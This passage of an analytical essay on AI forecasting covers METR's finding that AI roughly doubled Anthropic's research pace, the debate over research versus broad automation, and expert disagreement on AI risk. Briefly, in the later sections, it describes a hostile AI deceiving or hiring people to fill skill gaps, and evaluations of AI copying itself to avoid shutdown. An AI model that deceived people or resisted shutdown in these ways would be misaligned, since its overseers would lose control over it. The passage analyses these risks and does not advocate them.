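The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR concluded, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified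 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, but it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. People may overrate how much AI helps them. But both figures could be right, because by Amdahl's law a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would double the overall pace.

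Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

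METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. METR's evidence supports a much weaker claim, because AI was still mostly assisting people. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Epoch AI's test, in which models failed to match a recent human invention, also supports this conclusion.

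Outsiders can't check the assessment properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Progress might also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR also thought that causes other than AI's help had probably played a large role in late 2025. Still, a doubling caused mainly by AI is more than many well-informed people had expected for 2026, and it makes forecasts based only on older trends look slow.

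### Research or broad automation

Whether faster AI research would transform the economy is a separate question. Strong disagreement about it was one reason METR (2025) surveyed eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the effects of automated AI research.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case against in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D*. They argued that formal research and development accounts for only a small part of economic growth, and that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy. They also thought that research requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do many other jobs. On this view, broad automation would be well under way before AI had fully automated research, so completing an automated scientist would not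 suddenly transform a world that AI had barely changed. Erdil and Barnett later helped found Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

Their argument about value is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the question of timing, because research could add little to the economy directly and still determine when AI becomes able to do everything else. The order of events has also favoured their opponents so far, since METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of one company's research while most executives elsewhere still reported no effect on productivity. But AI has accelerated research without automating it, so nobody has yet tested their claim about full automation.

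The more AI speeds up research, the more the forecast depends on whether AI can also speed up integration work. Suppose a hospital needs an AI that would take six years of research at the old pace and then two years of integration work. If research goes twice as fast, the hospital waits five years instead of eight. If research goes ten times as fast, the hospital waits 2.6 years, and integration takes two of them.

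MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to have a very large effect on science even if it isn't perfect. They estimate that the number of AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year models need a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have 2.5 times as much of it. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI and human effort were equal one year, total effort would be 13 times as large the next. They think this would lead to a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

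But, like Amodei, they expect slow experiments to hold back drug development, while mathematics and computational biology speed up much more. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, similarly suggest that AGI's arrival may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single jump. They also calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. One company might therefore be able to use a powerful AI on a few extremely hard problems long before everybody else could.

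### Danger without full generality

Many accounts of AI risk also begin with a system that is better than people at everything. José Luis Ricón argues in an essay on Nintil that AI could be dangerous even if no such system ever exists. An AI that can't write poetry, make bagels or fold clothes could still be a threat if it has the abilities that matter in a conflict over resources, such as planning, memory and speed. Ricón compares it to an army, which can win without being superior in every respect.

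To make the case harder, Ricón assumes the AI can't invent exotic weapons, improve itself very much or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. Ricón also assumes that its goal is hostile and that safety research has failed, so the essay is about what such an AI could do, not how likely anyone is to build one. How much it could do also depends on its surroundings, from very little in a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle to a great deal in a society where strangers rent computing power and do business online.

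Jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI's abilities, is only a partial protection. A plan that needs ten skills will fail if the AI lacks one of them and can't get help. But an AI could hire or deceive a person to do the missing part, and a criminal using an AI can do that part himself. For this kind of risk, the relevant date is when some system first has a dangerous combination of abilities, which could be years before people agree that AGI exists.

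The assumption can also make people too relaxed about problems other than a hostile AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise a common "all or nothing" view, in which people either lose control of superintelligent AI or keep control and use it to solve all their other problems. If that were true, there would be little point in working on anything but control. They argue that some problems will arrive before an AI able to solve them. New weapons, for instance, might come from systems that are good at biology but no help with diplomacy.

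Other solutions work only if they are adopted in advance. Countries might agree to share the power that advanced AI brings while none of them knows which will develop it first, but a country that has already done so has much less reason to agree. Slow institutions also need to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's history happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. An AI adviser could have given President Kennedy excellent options in seconds, but Kennedy would still have had to understand them, choose one and persuade others to agree. Among other things, they recommend removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government before governments urgently need it, which amounts to doing the integration work early.

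### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Neither group changed its forecasts much. At the end, the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

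The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that broad AI was coming, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

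Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four questions: how long AI will take to go far beyond people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society will respond. Some sceptics also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do that much harm, and that people would still have to do a long tail of tasks. These are partly doubts about readiness and about whether the last weak links will disappear. But the second question is about AI's goals, so rejecting the God-in-a-box assumption wouldn't help a forecaster answer it.

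The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were also much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

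Little that could happen by 2030 seemed likely to bring the two groups much closer to agreement. One of the best tests they found was whether evaluators would show that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than about theoretical arguments. Many advances in AI's abilities, and its near-term effects on the economy, weren't strong tests for either group, so even the mathematical proofs of 2026 might not have changed many of their minds about the risk.
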